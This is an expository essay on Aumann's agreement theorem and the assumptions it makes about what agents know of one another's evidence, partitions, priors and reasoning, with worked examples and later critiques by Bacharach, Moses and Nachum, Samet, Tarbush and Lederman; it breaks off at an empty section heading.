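# Aumann's agreement theorem when agents cannot know one another's evidence or reasoning

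## What the agreement theorem says and what it assumes agents know

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability theory about two people who start from the same probabilities and then receive different evidence. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The usual slogan is that such people cannot agree to disagree. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

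The result is surprising because private evidence seems like a good reason for two opinions to differ. In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey used the theorem to show that, under similar assumptions, people will not trade with each other merely because each has private information. Yet scientists and jurors do disagree openly, sometimes for years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), either they lack common knowledge of one another's opinions or of how they formed them, or they started from different probabilities.

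Both explanations depend on what one person can know about another's mind, so it matters exactly how much of that knowledge the theorem assumes. Most of these assumptions are in the definitions.

### States, evidence and posteriors

A state is a full description of one way things might be, including what each person learns. An event is a set of states. A prior is a probability distribution over the states, and a common prior is one that both people start with.

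An information partition represents each person's evidence by dividing the states into cells that do not overlap. Each person learns only which cell contains the true state. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example with six states, which can be pictured as the faces of a hidden die, and two people, here called Ann and Bob. Ann's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5} and {6}. Bob's are {1,2}, {3,4}, {5} and {6}. If the die shows 3, Ann learns that it shows 1, 2 or 3, and Bob learns that it shows 3 or 4. A person knows an event when it contains every state in her cell, so Ann knows that the number is below 4, but Bob does not.

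A posterior is the probability a person gives an event after taking in her evidence. She forms it by conditionalisation, which means ruling out every state outside her cell and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1. Her posterior for the event E, given the cell C, is P(E ∩ C) / P(C), so every cell must have a prior probability above zero. If a fair die lands on 3, Ann's posterior for the event "2 or 3" is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/2.

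Bob's posterior is 1/2 at states 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 0 at 5 and 6. The set {1,2,3,4} is therefore the event that his posterior is 1/2, and Ann can know or fail to know this event like any other. At 3 she knows it, because her cell {1,2,3} lies inside {1,2,3,4}. At 4 she does not, because she cannot rule out 5.

### Common knowledge

An event is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which every student happens to know that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, though each student may think that she alone knows it. When one of them says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

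The die shows that Ann and Bob can reach one level of knowledge without reaching the next. If the roll is 4, both know the event "3 or more". But Bob cannot rule out 3, and at 3 Ann's cell would be {1,2,3}, so Bob does not know that Ann knows. If the roll is 5, both know the event, and each knows that the other knows it. But Ann cannot rule out 4, where Bob would not know that she knows, so she does not know that Bob knows that she knows. The list of "knows that" continues without end only at 6, because each person's cell there contains only 6.

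Aumann's definition of common knowledge makes it unnecessary to check the endless list item by item. Merging cells of a partition makes it coarser, and the finest partition that can be reached this way from both Ann's and Bob's is called their meet. An event is common knowledge at a state exactly when the meet's cell containing that state lies inside the event. Liang finds this cell by imagining an ant that starts at the true state and can walk anywhere within Ann's cell, then anywhere within Bob's cell for the state it has reached, then within Ann's again, and so on. Each leg of the walk corresponds to one more "knows that" in the endless list. From 5 the ant reaches 4 through Ann's cell, 3 through Bob's, and 1 and 2 through Ann's. From 6 it cannot move. The meet therefore has the cells {1,2,3,4,5} and {6}, and "3 or more" is common knowledge only at 6.

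*Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) uses a third definition. An event is self-evident if everyone knows it whenever it happens, and an event is common knowledge when a self-evident event occurs that implies it. All three definitions are equivalent. Common knowledge was studied before Aumann's paper. Friedell analysed it mathematically in a 1967 technical report, and the philosopher David Lewis built his book *Convention* (1969) around it.

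### The proof

Let P be the common prior, E an event, and M the cell of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for E is p and that Bob's is q.

1. M consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, because coarsening merges cells and never splits them. Call these cells C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ.
2. Ann's posterior is p on every one of them. It is common knowledge that her posterior is p, which means that "Ann's posterior is p" holds throughout M.
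3. For each cell Cₖ, then, P(E ∩ Cₖ) / P(Cₖ) = p, or P(E ∩ Cₖ) = p × P(Cₖ).
4. Add up these equations over all of Ann's cells in M. The left sides come to P(E ∩ M) and the right sides to p × P(M), so P(E ∩ M) = p × P(M).
5. M also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition. The same steps with his cells give P(E ∩ M) = q × P(M).
6. P(M) is greater than zero, so p = q.

For example, someone hides a coin under one of nine cups arranged in three rows and three columns, and every cup is equally likely. Ann learns the row and Bob learns the column. The event is that the coin lies on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Each row and each column has one diagonal cup, so Ann's and Bob's posteriors are both 1/3 whichever row and column they learn, and both posteriors are common knowledge. The posteriors must agree because the proof amounts to counting the same cups twice, once by rows and once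 by columns. Their shared value, P(E ∩ M) / P(M), is the probability that someone would give the event if she knew only what is common knowledge between Ann and Bob.

Each line of the proof depends on an assumption. Step 3 holds only if Ann conditionalises. Step 4 requires cells that do not overlap, since otherwise some states would be counted twice. Step 6 works because Ann's and Bob's equations use the same P.

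Agreement can fail if the requirement of positive probability is dropped. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, give an example with four states a, b, c and d, where the shared prior puts all its weight on d and the true state is b. Ann learns {b,c} and Bob learns {a,b,c}. The prior gave both of these events probability zero, so it doesn't determine what Ann and Bob should now believe. In the example, Ann becomes certain of b and Bob becomes certain of c. Ann therefore gives b probability 1 and Bob gives it probability 0, and both are certain of this, certain of each other's certainty, and so on. The example depends both on the zero probabilities and on replacing knowledge with certainty, which means probability 1 and is weaker than knowledge. In a later paper, Aumann defended positive probabilities on the grounds that people treat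 only a finite collection of salient states as really possible, so the rest can be dropped from the model.

### Knowing each other's posteriors is not enough

The theorem applies only when the agents' posteriors are common knowledge. As *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) points out, for a given prior, pair of partitions and pair of posteriors, there may be no state at which this holds. Without common knowledge, the posteriors can differ even when each agent knows the other's. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Ann's partition has cells {a,b} and {c,d}, Bob's has cells {a,b,c} and {d}, and the event they assess is {a,d}.

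| True state | Ann learns | Ann's posterior | Bob learns | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | {a,b} | 1/2 | {a,b,c} | 1/3 |
| b | {a,b} | 1/2 | {a,b,c} | 1/3 |
| c | {c,d} | 1/2 | {a,b,c} | 1/3 |
| d | {c,d} | 1/2 | {d} | 1 |

Let the true state be a. Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. These posteriors differ even though each agent knows the other's. Bob knows Ann's because it is 1/2 in every state. Ann knows Bob's because it is 1/3 at both a and b, the only states she cannot rule out.

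Bob's posterior is not common knowledge, because he does not know that Ann knows it. He cannot rule out c, where Ann would have learned {c,d} and would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or, at d, 1. From a, one can reach b through Ann's cell, then c through Bob's, then d through Ann's, so M is the whole set of states, and Bob's posterior is not constant on it. The only part of the proof that fails is step 2, as applied to Bob. Averaged over the four states, his posterior still equals Ann's 1/2, since it is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth.

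Ann and Bob can reach agreement by talking. Bob says "1/3". Ann already knew that, but once he says it aloud, both of them can rule out d, and both know that they can. If the true state were c, Ann would now know it and say "0". She says "1/2" again, which rules out c, so Bob is left with {a,b} and moves to 1/2. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges end in agreement. When there are finitely many states, Liang notes, agreement takes fewer rounds than the total number of cells in the two partitions.

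### What has to be known, and what can stay private

The theorem assumes that the agents have common knowledge of their posteriors and understand the structure behind them. They need not share all their evidence, although many people take the theorem to be about agents who have. In the cup example, Ann never learns Bob's column and Bob never learns Ann's row. Agents who had shared all their evidence would hardly need a theorem, because two people who conditionalise the same prior on the same evidence get the same posterior at once.

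"Structure" here means the partitions. Someone who knows Bob's partition knows what he would learn in each state, but may not know what he has actually learned. Two doctors treating the same patient may each know which tests the other has ordered, and how reliable the tests are, without having seen the results. The theorem assumes this knowledge about the tests but allows the results to stay private.

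The assumption that agents know one another's partitions is easy to miss because Aumann's one-sentence statement of the theorem mentions only equal priors and common knowledge of the posteriors. But Liang points out that the model makes this assumption, and a forum post, *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, lists common knowledge of the partitions as an explicit condition of the theorem. The examples show why it is needed. To find out whether she knows Bob's posterior, Ann goes through the states in her own cell and works out what Bob would have learned and concluded at each one. She could not do this if she had no idea what he would learn at each state.

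### Four kinds of opacity

A mental state is opaque to an agent if she is not certain of it. There are four kinds of opacity, which one has to keep apart because they bear on the theorem so differently:

- (a) opacity of evidence: which evidence the other person received, that is, which cell he is in;
- (b) opacity of information structure: what he would have learned in each state, that is, what his cells are;
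- (c) opacity of prior or reasoning: which probabilities he started from, and how he gets from evidence to opinion;
- (d) opacity of one's own state: what one's own evidence is, or what one believes.

The theorem does not require agents to know each other's evidence. Ann may know almost nothing about which cell of his partition Bob is in, as long as their posteriors are common knowledge.

As it stands, the model cannot represent an agent who is unsure of another agent's partition. In the four-state conversation, Bob ruled out c because he knew that Ann's cells were {a,b} and {c,d}. If he had thought they might be {a,c} and {b,d}, he could not have ruled out c from her second "1/2", because she would also have said "1/2" after hearing him if she had learned {a,c}. Aumann held that assuming commonly known partitions involves no loss of generality, while *How canonical is the canonical model?*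 (1999) describes the assumption as "an informal but meaningful meta-assumption".

The theorem also does not cover agents who do not know each other's priors or reasoning, though this is harder to see. The proof uses one P for both people and for every cell in M, which assumes more than that their priors are equal. Lederman separates the two claims in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. Ann and Bob may have the same prior even if it is not common knowledge which prior that is, and they may both conditionalise even if it is not common knowledge that they do. If Ann is not sure how Bob updates, she can always attribute a difference between them to a mistake in his updating.

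The theorem does not require agents to know their own states fully. A partition guarantees that an agent who knows something knows that she knows it (positive introspection), and that an agent who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't (negative introspection). People often lack negative introspection. Suppose someone always notices when her smoke alarm rings but never notices when it is silent. If it rings, she knows that it is ringing. If it is silent, she cannot rule out that it is ringing, because it does not occur to her that she would have heard it. She learns {ringing} in the first case and {ringing, silent} in the second, and since these sets overlap, they do not form a partition. Samet proved in 1990 that the theorem still holds for people who are ignorant of their own ignorance in this way. Positive introspection is harder to give up. Lederman keeps it in his generalised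 version of the theorem, and Yang and Brandenburger break the theorem into four ingredients, one of which is the closely related assumption that agents are certain of their own beliefs.

There are four main views on how much all this matters. Aumann holds that a rich enough description of the states can include any uncertainty about other minds. Lederman objects that the model then contains certainties that real people lack, and that without them people with a common prior can agree to disagree. An intermediate view, supported by work such as *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026), is that slight uncertainty allows only slight disagreement. The fourth view relies on the record of what agents have announced and how often they were right, rather than on knowledge of their minds. *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022)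 shows that a transcript of two agents' announced probabilities can be enough to prove that they never had a common prior.

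## The view that ignorance about other minds can be built into the model

Aumann expected the objection that his theorem assumes people know too much about one another's partitions. He answered in the 1976 paper that treating the partitions as commonly known loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets her information there. If he is right, an agent's uncertainty about another's information structure doesn't undermine the theorem and only shows that the states were described in too little detail.

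### Why the assumption might cost nothing

Suppose two doctors, Ann and Bob, treat the same patient, and Ann isn't sure whether Bob ordered a blood test or a scan. His choice of test is a fact about the world, just like the patient's illness. The model needs a separate state for each possible combination of relevant facts, so "infection, blood test" and "infection, scan" are two states. A model that treats them as one state can't represent Ann's doubt until that state is split.

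After the split, each state's description includes what Bob learns in that state. His cell at a state is the set of states in which he learns the same thing, so anyone who can read the descriptions can work it out. Ann may have no idea which state is true, but she knows what Bob would learn in each one. On this reading, common knowledge of the partitions only requires Ann to understand what the states mean, which takes very little insight into Bob's mind.

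### Adding states

Liang illustrates the construction with a small example. A number is either 1 or 2, and at first both Ann and Bob see it, so each has the cells {1} and {2}. If Ann is instead unsure whether Bob saw the number, four states replace the two. Each number is marked c if Bob's information is complete and t if it is trivial, meaning that he learned nothing. Ann sees only the number, so her cells are {1c, 1t} and {2c, 2t}. Bob's are {1c}, {2c} and {1t, 2t}. At 1c both know that the number is 1, but Ann does not know that Bob knows it. Her doubt about Bob's partition has become ordinary doubt about which state is true, and both partitions are common knowledge again in the new model.

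The same step deals with the conversation over the states a, b, c and d, in which Bob had learned {a,b,c} and the event was {a,d}. Bob now thinks that Ann's cells are equally likely to be {a,b} and {c,d} or {a,c} and {b,d}. Marking each state with x for the first pair of cells and y for the second gives eight states. Once Bob has said "1/3", Ann can rule out d. At cx or by, this would leave her with only the actual state, which is outside the event, so she would say "0". She says "1/2" instead, which leaves Bob with ax, bx, ay and cy. Two of these four belong to the event, so he moves to 1/2 as before, without finding out whether Ann had ruled out b or c.

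### A coin and an unknown number of tosses

Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. A numerical version shows how people can work out hidden facts about each other's evidence from announcements alone. At the start, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Ann and Bob want to know the probability that the next toss will land heads. Each has already tossed the coin in private, either once or four times with equal probability, and neither knows how many tosses the other had. Ann saw HHHT and Bob saw HTTT.

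With this prior, someone who has seen h heads and t tails assigns probability (h + 1) / (h + t + 2) to heads on the next toss. Ann therefore announces 4/6, or 2/3, and Bob announces 2/6, or 1/3. Neither can tell from the other's announcement how many tosses the other saw, since a single head also leads to 2/3 and a single tail to 1/3.

A state in this model lists Ann's tosses, Bob's tosses and the next toss. One toss can turn out in 2 ways and four tosses in 16, so each person has 18 possible records and there are 18 × 18 × 2 = 648 states. Ann's partition has 18 cells, one for each record. Bob knows this partition, although he does not know how often Ann tossed the coin.

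When Ann hears "1/3", she has two explanations to compare. The prior probability of any particular sequence with h heads and t tails is h! t! / (h + t + 1)!.

1. Bob may have tossed once and seen a tail. His toss and Ann's four then make three heads and two tails, with probability 3! 2! / 6! = 1/60.
2. Bob may have tossed four times and seen one head. The head could have come in any of four places, and each time their eight tosses make four heads and four tails. The probability is 4 × 4! 4! / 9! = 2/315.
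3. One toss and four tosses were equally likely beforehand, so the odds between the explanations are 1/60 to 2/315, or 21 to 8.
4. If Bob tossed once, Ann should give heads 4/7. If he tossed four times, she should give it 1/2. Her new probability is (21/29)(4/7) + (8/29)(1/2) = 16/29.

By symmetry, Bob moves to 13/29. They learn much more from these second numbers than from the first. If Ann had seen only one head, the odds between the two explanations would have been 5 to 2, and she would have moved to (5/7)(1/2) + (2/7)(3/7) = 47/98. The last column of the table shows what she would say if she were certain that Bob had tossed only once.

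| What Ann saw | First announcement | After hearing "1/3", if Bob may have tossed once or four times | After hearing "1/3", if she is certain that Bob tossed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss, heads | 2/3 | 47/98 (about 0.480) | 1/2 |
| Four tosses, three heads | 2/3 | 16/29 (about 0.552) | 4/7 |

Ann says "16/29", which tells Bob that she tossed four times and saw three heads. Bob says "13/29", which tells Ann that he tossed four times and saw one head. Both now know that the eight tosses produced four heads and four tails, and both move to 1/2. If everyone had known from the start that each person tossed once, and one had seen a head and the other a tail, they would have reached 1/2 after a single exchange. Uncertainty about the number of tosses adds one more exchange.

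The chances need not be equal. Any chance of four tosses strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same final answer, as long as Ann and Bob use the same one and have common knowledge that they do. If the chance were only 1%, for example, Ann would say about 0.571 in the second round, while someone with a single head would say about 0.4997, so Bob could still tell the two cases apart.

### When nobody has the doubt

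The outcome changes when the agents give the truth a probability of zero. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same records as before, but each is wrongly certain that the other tossed only once and assumes the other thinks likewise. Their first announcements are again 2/3 and 1/3. Ann concludes that Bob saw a single tail, adds it to her own four tosses and moves to 4/7. Bob concludes that Ann saw a single head and moves to 3/7.

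Bob thinks that Ann has one head of her own and one tail that she has inferred from his announcement, so he is certain that she will say "1/2". She says "4/7" instead. His model gives that announcement probability zero, so he cannot conditionalise on it without dividing by zero. Ann has the same problem when she hears "3/7". With different tosses, this could have happened even sooner. If Bob had seen two heads in four tosses, his opening "1/2" would already have been impossible on Ann's model, in which he has seen a single toss and can only say "1/3" or "2/3".

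A defender of Aumann can reply that Ann and Bob did not follow his advice, because they left out states in which the other person tossed four times. With those states included, even at a probability of 1%, they would have reached 1/2. This is correct, but it doesn't help Ann and Bob while they are talking, since neither has any reason to think that a state is missing. Aumann's argument shows how to add a doubt that somebody already has, which is no help to people who are certain and wrong.

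### Doubts about doubts

Ann and Bob can also be mistaken about each other's estimates. Suppose Ann puts the chance that Bob had four tosses at 1/2, but Bob is certain that she puts it at 3/10. He then expects her second announcement to be about 0.561 or about 0.490, depending on what she saw. She says "16/29", which is about 0.552 and matches neither value, so he again can't interpret her announcement. To avoid this, the states have to include Ann's estimate as well as Bob's tosses, along with what Bob thinks her estimate is, what she thinks he thinks it is, and so on.

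It isn't obvious that this process ends, and it also looks circular. A state describes what Bob considers possible, which is itself a set of states, so describing any state seems to require having all of them first.

Game theorists solved both problems by starting from the basic facts and adding beliefs one level at a time. Ann's first-order belief is a probability distribution over those facts, such as how the next toss will land. Her second-order belief is a joint distribution over the basic facts and Bob's first-order beliefs. Her third-order belief also covers his second-order beliefs, and the complete list is her belief hierarchy. The list must be coherent, so each belief has to match the one below it once the extra layer is ignored. If Ann gives heads a probability of 2/3 at the first level, the probabilities of all the cases with heads must also add up to 2/3 at the second.

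John Harsanyi found a short way to write such lists in his 1967 and 1968 papers on games with incomplete information. He gave each player a set of possible types, and each type a probability distribution over the basic facts and the other player's types. Adding a prior puts Liang's four states in this form. Suppose 1 and 2 are equally likely, and Bob sees the number with probability 3/4 whichever it is. Ann has two types, one for each number, and Bob has three, one for each of his cells. At 1c, Ann is certain that the number is 1. At the second level, she thinks there is a 3/4 probability that Bob is also certain of it and a 1/4 probability that he gives it probability 1/2. Bob is certain that Ann is certain, and at the third level he is certain that she gives only a 3/4 probability to his being certain. All further levels also follow from the four states and their probabilities.

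Harsanyi's device left open whether some beliefs about beliefs might not fit any set of types. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir answered this in 1985 by constructing, under mild mathematical conditions, a single space containing every coherent hierarchy. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a simpler construction in 1993. They proved that a coherent hierarchy determines exactly one probability distribution over the basic facts and the other person's entire hierarchy. If coherence is also common knowledge, meaning that everyone is certain of it, certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on, then every hierarchy in the space is a belief about the facts and the other hierarchies in the same space. The space therefore includes everything Ann could be unsure of. If she knew Bob's hierarchy, she would know what he believes, because the hierarchy consists of those beliefs.

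This is the strongest form of Aumann's claim, and it succeeds for probabilities. It also covers more than Aumann's remark about information. A hierarchy records what Bob believes but not how he came to believe it, so it can also represent Ann's doubts about his prior or his reasoning, as doubts about which beliefs he has. For knowledge, however, Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet proved in 1998 that no single knowledge space plays the role that Mertens and Zamir's space plays for probabilities.

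### What the larger model costs

The first drawback is that common knowledge becomes harder to get. In Liang's original model, with two states, the number is common knowledge. In the enlarged one, Ann's cells link 1c to 1t and 2t to 2c, and one of Bob's links 1t to 2t. All four states are therefore connected, and the only event that is common knowledge is the whole space. Ann's posterior for "the number is 1" is 1 or 0, and Bob's is 1, 1/2 or 0. Neither is the same throughout the space, so neither is common knowledge at any state, not even at 1c, where both are 1. The theorem remains true of this model, but it does not apply to Ann and Bob until they start to talk.

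The second drawback is that the proof needs one prior for the whole of the larger space. Ann and Bob must have started with the same opinion about the coin, and now also with the same probabilities for the number of tosses each would get and for every further fact about their minds that the states include. The Mertens–Zamir construction does not provide such a prior, because its space contains the hierarchies of people whose beliefs do not come from a common prior as well as those of people whose beliefs do.

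Ann and Bob, the pair who were certain of a single toss, have coherent beliefs, so the space contains those beliefs. They also started with the same uniform opinion about the bias. But no common prior that gives the true state a positive probability could have produced their beliefs. In the true state Bob tossed four times, and Ann gives that state zero probability. If she had conditionalised such a prior on her evidence, she would still give it some probability. The example leaves open whether people have any reason to expect a common prior over so large a space.

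Mistakes in reasoning raise a similar problem. The model can include states in which Bob misjudges his evidence, but the proof sums his posteriors over all of his cells in M, the cell of the meet, including cells he is not actually in. If he fails to conditionalise in even one of them, the sum may be wrong.

So Aumann was right that commonly known partitions do not limit what a model can describe. But the theorem's assumptions can become harder to satisfy as the model describes more, because the agents must share a prior about each added doubt, and each one is another way for common knowledge to fail. Lederman's countermodels start from this problem.

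### From probabilities to decisions

Descriptions this full caused an unexpected difficulty when the theorem was extended to decisions. Jonathan Cave (1983) and Michael Bacharach (1985) independently replaced posteriors with decisions of any kind, such as whether to operate or convict. Bacharach gave each person a decision function D, which assigns an action to every set of states. D(E) is the action she takes if E is all she knows. He then made two assumptions.

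- Like-mindedness: Ann and Bob have the same decision function, so they would do the same thing with the same information.
- The sure-thing principle: if E and F do not overlap and D(E) = D(F) = x, then D(E ∪ F) = x as well.

The statistician Leonard Savage named the second assumption. *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree* (Samet, 2022) returns to Savage's original story, in which a businessman considers buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win.

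Bacharach's theorem states that if like-minded people obey the sure-thing principle and their decisions are common knowledge, then their decisions are the same. The proof has the same structure as Aumann's. Ann takes the same action x on each of her cells in M, so D(M) = x by the sure-thing principle. Likewise, Bob takes the same action y on each of his cells in M, so D(M) = y. Since Ann and Bob are like-minded, they have the same decision function D, so x = y.

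Posteriors fit this pattern, because if E and F do not overlap and an event has probability 2/3 given each of them, it also has probability 2/3 given E ∪ F. This can fail when E and F overlap. With three equally likely states 1, 2 and 3, the event {2} has probability 1/2 given either {1,2} or {2,3}, but 1/3 given {1,2,3}.

### Moses and Nachum's objection

In 1990, Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum argued that Bacharach's two assumptions make no sense in a partition model. Ann's information is always one of her cells. Bacharach's proof depends on what she would do if her information were a union of several cells, but such a union can't be one of her cells because it would overlap with the cells it came from. She is never in the position that D(M) describes, unless M is a single cell. Like-mindedness has a similar problem because it depends on what Ann would do if her information were one of Bob's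 cells. *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results* (Tarbush 2016) reproduces Moses and Nachum's short proof that a set can be a cell for both people only if it is common knowledge between them whenever it contains the true state.

The union of Ann's cells does not represent Ann knowing less, and *Agreeing to disagree: a syntactic approach* (Tarbush, 2011) gives an example that explains why. A coin lies in a box. Ann looks into the box, and Bob sees her look but cannot see the coin. There are two states, heads and tails. Ann's cells are {heads} and {tails}, while Bob has the single cell {heads, tails}. Suppose the union of Ann's cells, {heads, tails}, is the information she would have if she did not know which side was up. In both states Ann has looked and knows which side is up, so anyone with that information knows that Ann knows. If Ann herself had it, she would know that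 she knows which side is up, but she would not know which side is up.

This results from negative introspection. If Ann knows a fact in one state but not in another, then in the second state she knows that she does not know it, which she does not know in the first. Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to Disagree: The Non-Probabilistic Case*, concludes that one can never rank a person's knowledge in two different states of a partition model. Either she knows exactly the same things in both, or she knows something in each that she does not know in the other.

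The difficulty has the same source as Aumann's defence of commonly known partitions, which relies on states that describe everyone's information as well as the coin. But when a state includes the fact that Ann has looked, merging states is not enough to make her ignorant, because each of them still includes that fact.

### Attempts to repair the theorem

Moses and Nachum themselves proposed a repair. They introduced a map that picks out the information relevant to the decision from each set of states, and let decisions depend only on that information. Tarbush objects in *Agreeing on decisions* (2013) that it is not always obvious how to find a map that meets their conditions. Moses and Nachum also apply the sure-thing principle to overlapping sets, but the example with three states shows that probabilities need not obey the principle on such sets.

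In *Agreeing on Decisions*, Aumann and Hart accept that Moses and Nachum found a flaw and offer a formulation that avoids it. They describe information with sentences in a formal language instead of sets of states. According to Tarbush, they also require that decisions depend only on what a person knows about basic facts, such as whether it is raining, and not on what she knows about other people's knowledge. This requirement removes the contradiction in the coin example, because one can describe ignorance about the coin without mentioning who has looked into the box. It also excludes a large class of decisions, such as whether to buy a used car, where the buyer cares a great deal about what the seller knows.

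In 2010, Samet fixed the problem by comparing two people in the same state, which partition models allow. His principle is that if Bob knows that Alice knows everything he knows, and he also knows her decision, he makes the same decision. He illustrates it with two detectives from the same police academy, a story that Aumann attributed to Bacharach. Alice and Bob gather evidence together until Bob goes home, and Alice continues without him. Bob knows that she uses the same method as he does, so if he learns her decision, he knows what he would have decided with her evidence.

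This principle is not enough for an agreement theorem, because it may be that neither detective ever knows as much as the other. Samet therefore adds a third detective who gets all his information from television and never knows anything that the others do not. Samet assumes that one can always add such a detective and give him decisions that obey the principle. In the proof, the third detective knows exactly what is common knowledge between the other two. If Alice's and Bob's decisions are common knowledge, he knows both decisions, and he also knows that Alice and Bob each know at least as much as he does. He must then make the same decision as each of them, so Alice and Bob make the same decision. Nobody's decision depends on a union of her own cells.

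Samet replaced this assumption in 2022 with one that is exactly as strong as the theorem needs. He proposes that if Ann would make the same decision with each of several bodies of knowledge, only what they have in common is relevant to her decision. If Bob would also make a single decision with each of several bodies of knowledge, and these have the same common part as Ann's, the two must decide alike. Samet proves that this principle holds if and only if people cannot have common knowledge of different decisions, and that the equivalence holds even without negative introspection. Because the two are equivalent, the principle gives someone who doubts the theorem's conclusion little independent reason to accept it.

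Tarbush's solution is to add the missing states of ignorance to the model. In his 2016 example, Ann takes an umbrella for shade when she knows it is very sunny, and for shelter when she knows it is raining hard. The sure-thing principle says that she should also take one when she knows only that it is one or the other, but in the original model she always knows the weather. Tarbush adds counterfactual states at which she considers both kinds of weather possible. No one in the model ever considers these states possible, and everyone else's information there stays as it was, so no one else is aware of Ann's ignorance. Every union of her cells now corresponds to something she could believe, and the agreement theorem follows.

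At one of the added states, Ann does not know what the weather is but believes that she does, because she knows it in both of the states she considers possible. In Tarbush's structure, the contradiction from the coin example becomes a false belief about her own mind, which a partition model would forbid. Tarbush also changed his interpretation of the added states. In his 2013 version, Ann imagines being more ignorant. In the 2016 paper she actually is more ignorant, because he finds it less convincing that the sure-thing principle should determine what she would do in an imagined state of ignorance.

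### Whether the objection reaches Aumann's theorem

Aumann's own proof also combines cells. It arrives at P(E ∩ M) / P(M), the probability of E given a union of Ann's cells, and she may never have that union as her information. The proof needs no assumption about what she would think if she did. The prior gives every set of states a probability, so this number is defined whether or not anyone could ever hold it as an opinion, and it equals p by addition alone. Bacharach, by contrast, had to assume what someone would do with less information.

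The objection therefore does not undermine the theorem about probabilities. Tarbush notes that posteriors trivially satisfy the sure-thing principle, and that even Bacharach's result contains no formal error, only assumptions that are hard to interpret. Samet derives Aumann's theorem as a special case of his own theorem, which avoids the disputed unions. The objection also does not affect decisions that maximise expected value if people share the probabilities and the values, because one can calculate what those imply for any set of states. Cave had already observed that such decisions satisfy the principle. The objection does apply to decision rules that are not based on such a calculation.

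It does, however, affect how we can explain Aumann's theorem. The imaginary person who knows only what is common knowledge between Ann and Bob, and whose opinion is the value they agree on, usually cannot be Ann or Bob in any state of the model. She has to be a third person, like Samet's television-watching detective. The common prior has the same problem if we read it as what Ann believed before she learned anything. Her information would then have been the set of all states, and she never has that information in the model if her partition has more than one cell. We can treat the earlier Ann as a separate agent, as Samet does with the businessman before and after the election, or treat the prior as a mathematical device rather than anyone's opinion.

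## The view that the theorem fails without hidden certainties

Lederman built his countermodels to explain open disagreements, like those among scientists and jurors, which the theorem seems to rule out. In 1995 Stephen Morris called such disagreements perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors. He reasoned that rational people with common priors could never disagree publicly, but people who seem rational often do.

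Lederman replied in 2015 that this argument needs further premises, which are hard to defend. The scientists may share a prior, conditionalise on their evidence and make no mistakes, yet still disagree openly if they lack common knowledge of these facts. He sets aside two quicker replies. One is that the scientists are irrational, but then it is unclear who is rational. The other is that they lack common knowledge of one another's opinions. He finds this more promising but does not rely on it, because many researchers think people have common knowledge extremely often.

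He wants to protect the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that a given body of evidence allows at most one fully rational attitude to any proposition. In its Bayesian form, there is a single rational prior, and a fully rational person gets her probabilities by conditionalising it on her evidence. If people with a common prior could never disagree openly, every open disagreement between rational people would refute this thesis. Such disagreements would also count against the weaker claim that people with the same training share a prior about their own subject.

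### What is true and what everyone knows

Lederman finds four conditions in Aumann's proof, each of which has a weak and a strong version.

| Condition | Weak version | Version in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Ann and Bob have the same prior | They have common knowledge of which prior they share |
| Updating | Both conditionalise | They have common knowledge that both do |
| Positive introspection | Whoever knows something knows that she knows it | They have common knowledge that this holds for both |
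| Truth | Both update only on truths | They have common knowledge that both do |

The usual arguments support at most the weak versions. Aumann's reason for assuming a common prior, for example, is that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. This is a reason to think Ann and Bob have the same prior, but it does not show that they know what that prior is.

The standard model turns the weak versions into the strong ones without argument. It has one prior for all states and imposes the other conditions at every state. Whatever is true at every state is common knowledge, since nobody considers possible a state where it is false.

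In Lederman's models, each state specifies each person's prior and posterior as well as her evidence, so a prior can vary from state to state. He marks one state as actual and requires the weak versions to hold there, though they may fail at other states. Those other states still affect what is common knowledge if someone cannot rule them out, or cannot rule out that someone else cannot rule them out.

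### Evens and Odds

The six states are again the faces of a die, numbered 1 to 6. Evens learns {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}, and her prior is uniform at every state. Odds learns {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. His prior is uniform at states 1, 2 and 3, but at 4, 5 and 6 it gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the other five. Both always conditionalise. The event is that the number is even.

Evens's posterior is 1/2 in each of her cells. If Odds learns {1,2,3}, his posterior is 1/3. If he learns {4,5,6}, it is (1/9 + 1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9), which is also 1/3. Neither posterior depends on the state, so both are common knowledge even though they differ.

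Suppose the actual state is 1. Evens and Odds have the same prior in that state, and each knows that they do. But Odds cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, Evens would have learned {3,4} and so could not have ruled out state 4, where their priors differ. They therefore share a prior, but it is not common knowledge that they do.

Aumann's proof fails at the step that adds up the equations for Odds's two cells, because that step requires a single P and Odds has two. If his prior had been uniform everywhere, his posterior would have been 2/3 after learning {4,5,6}. His posteriors would then have averaged 1/2, matching Evens's, but his posterior would no longer have been common knowledge.

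### Leo and Ulrich

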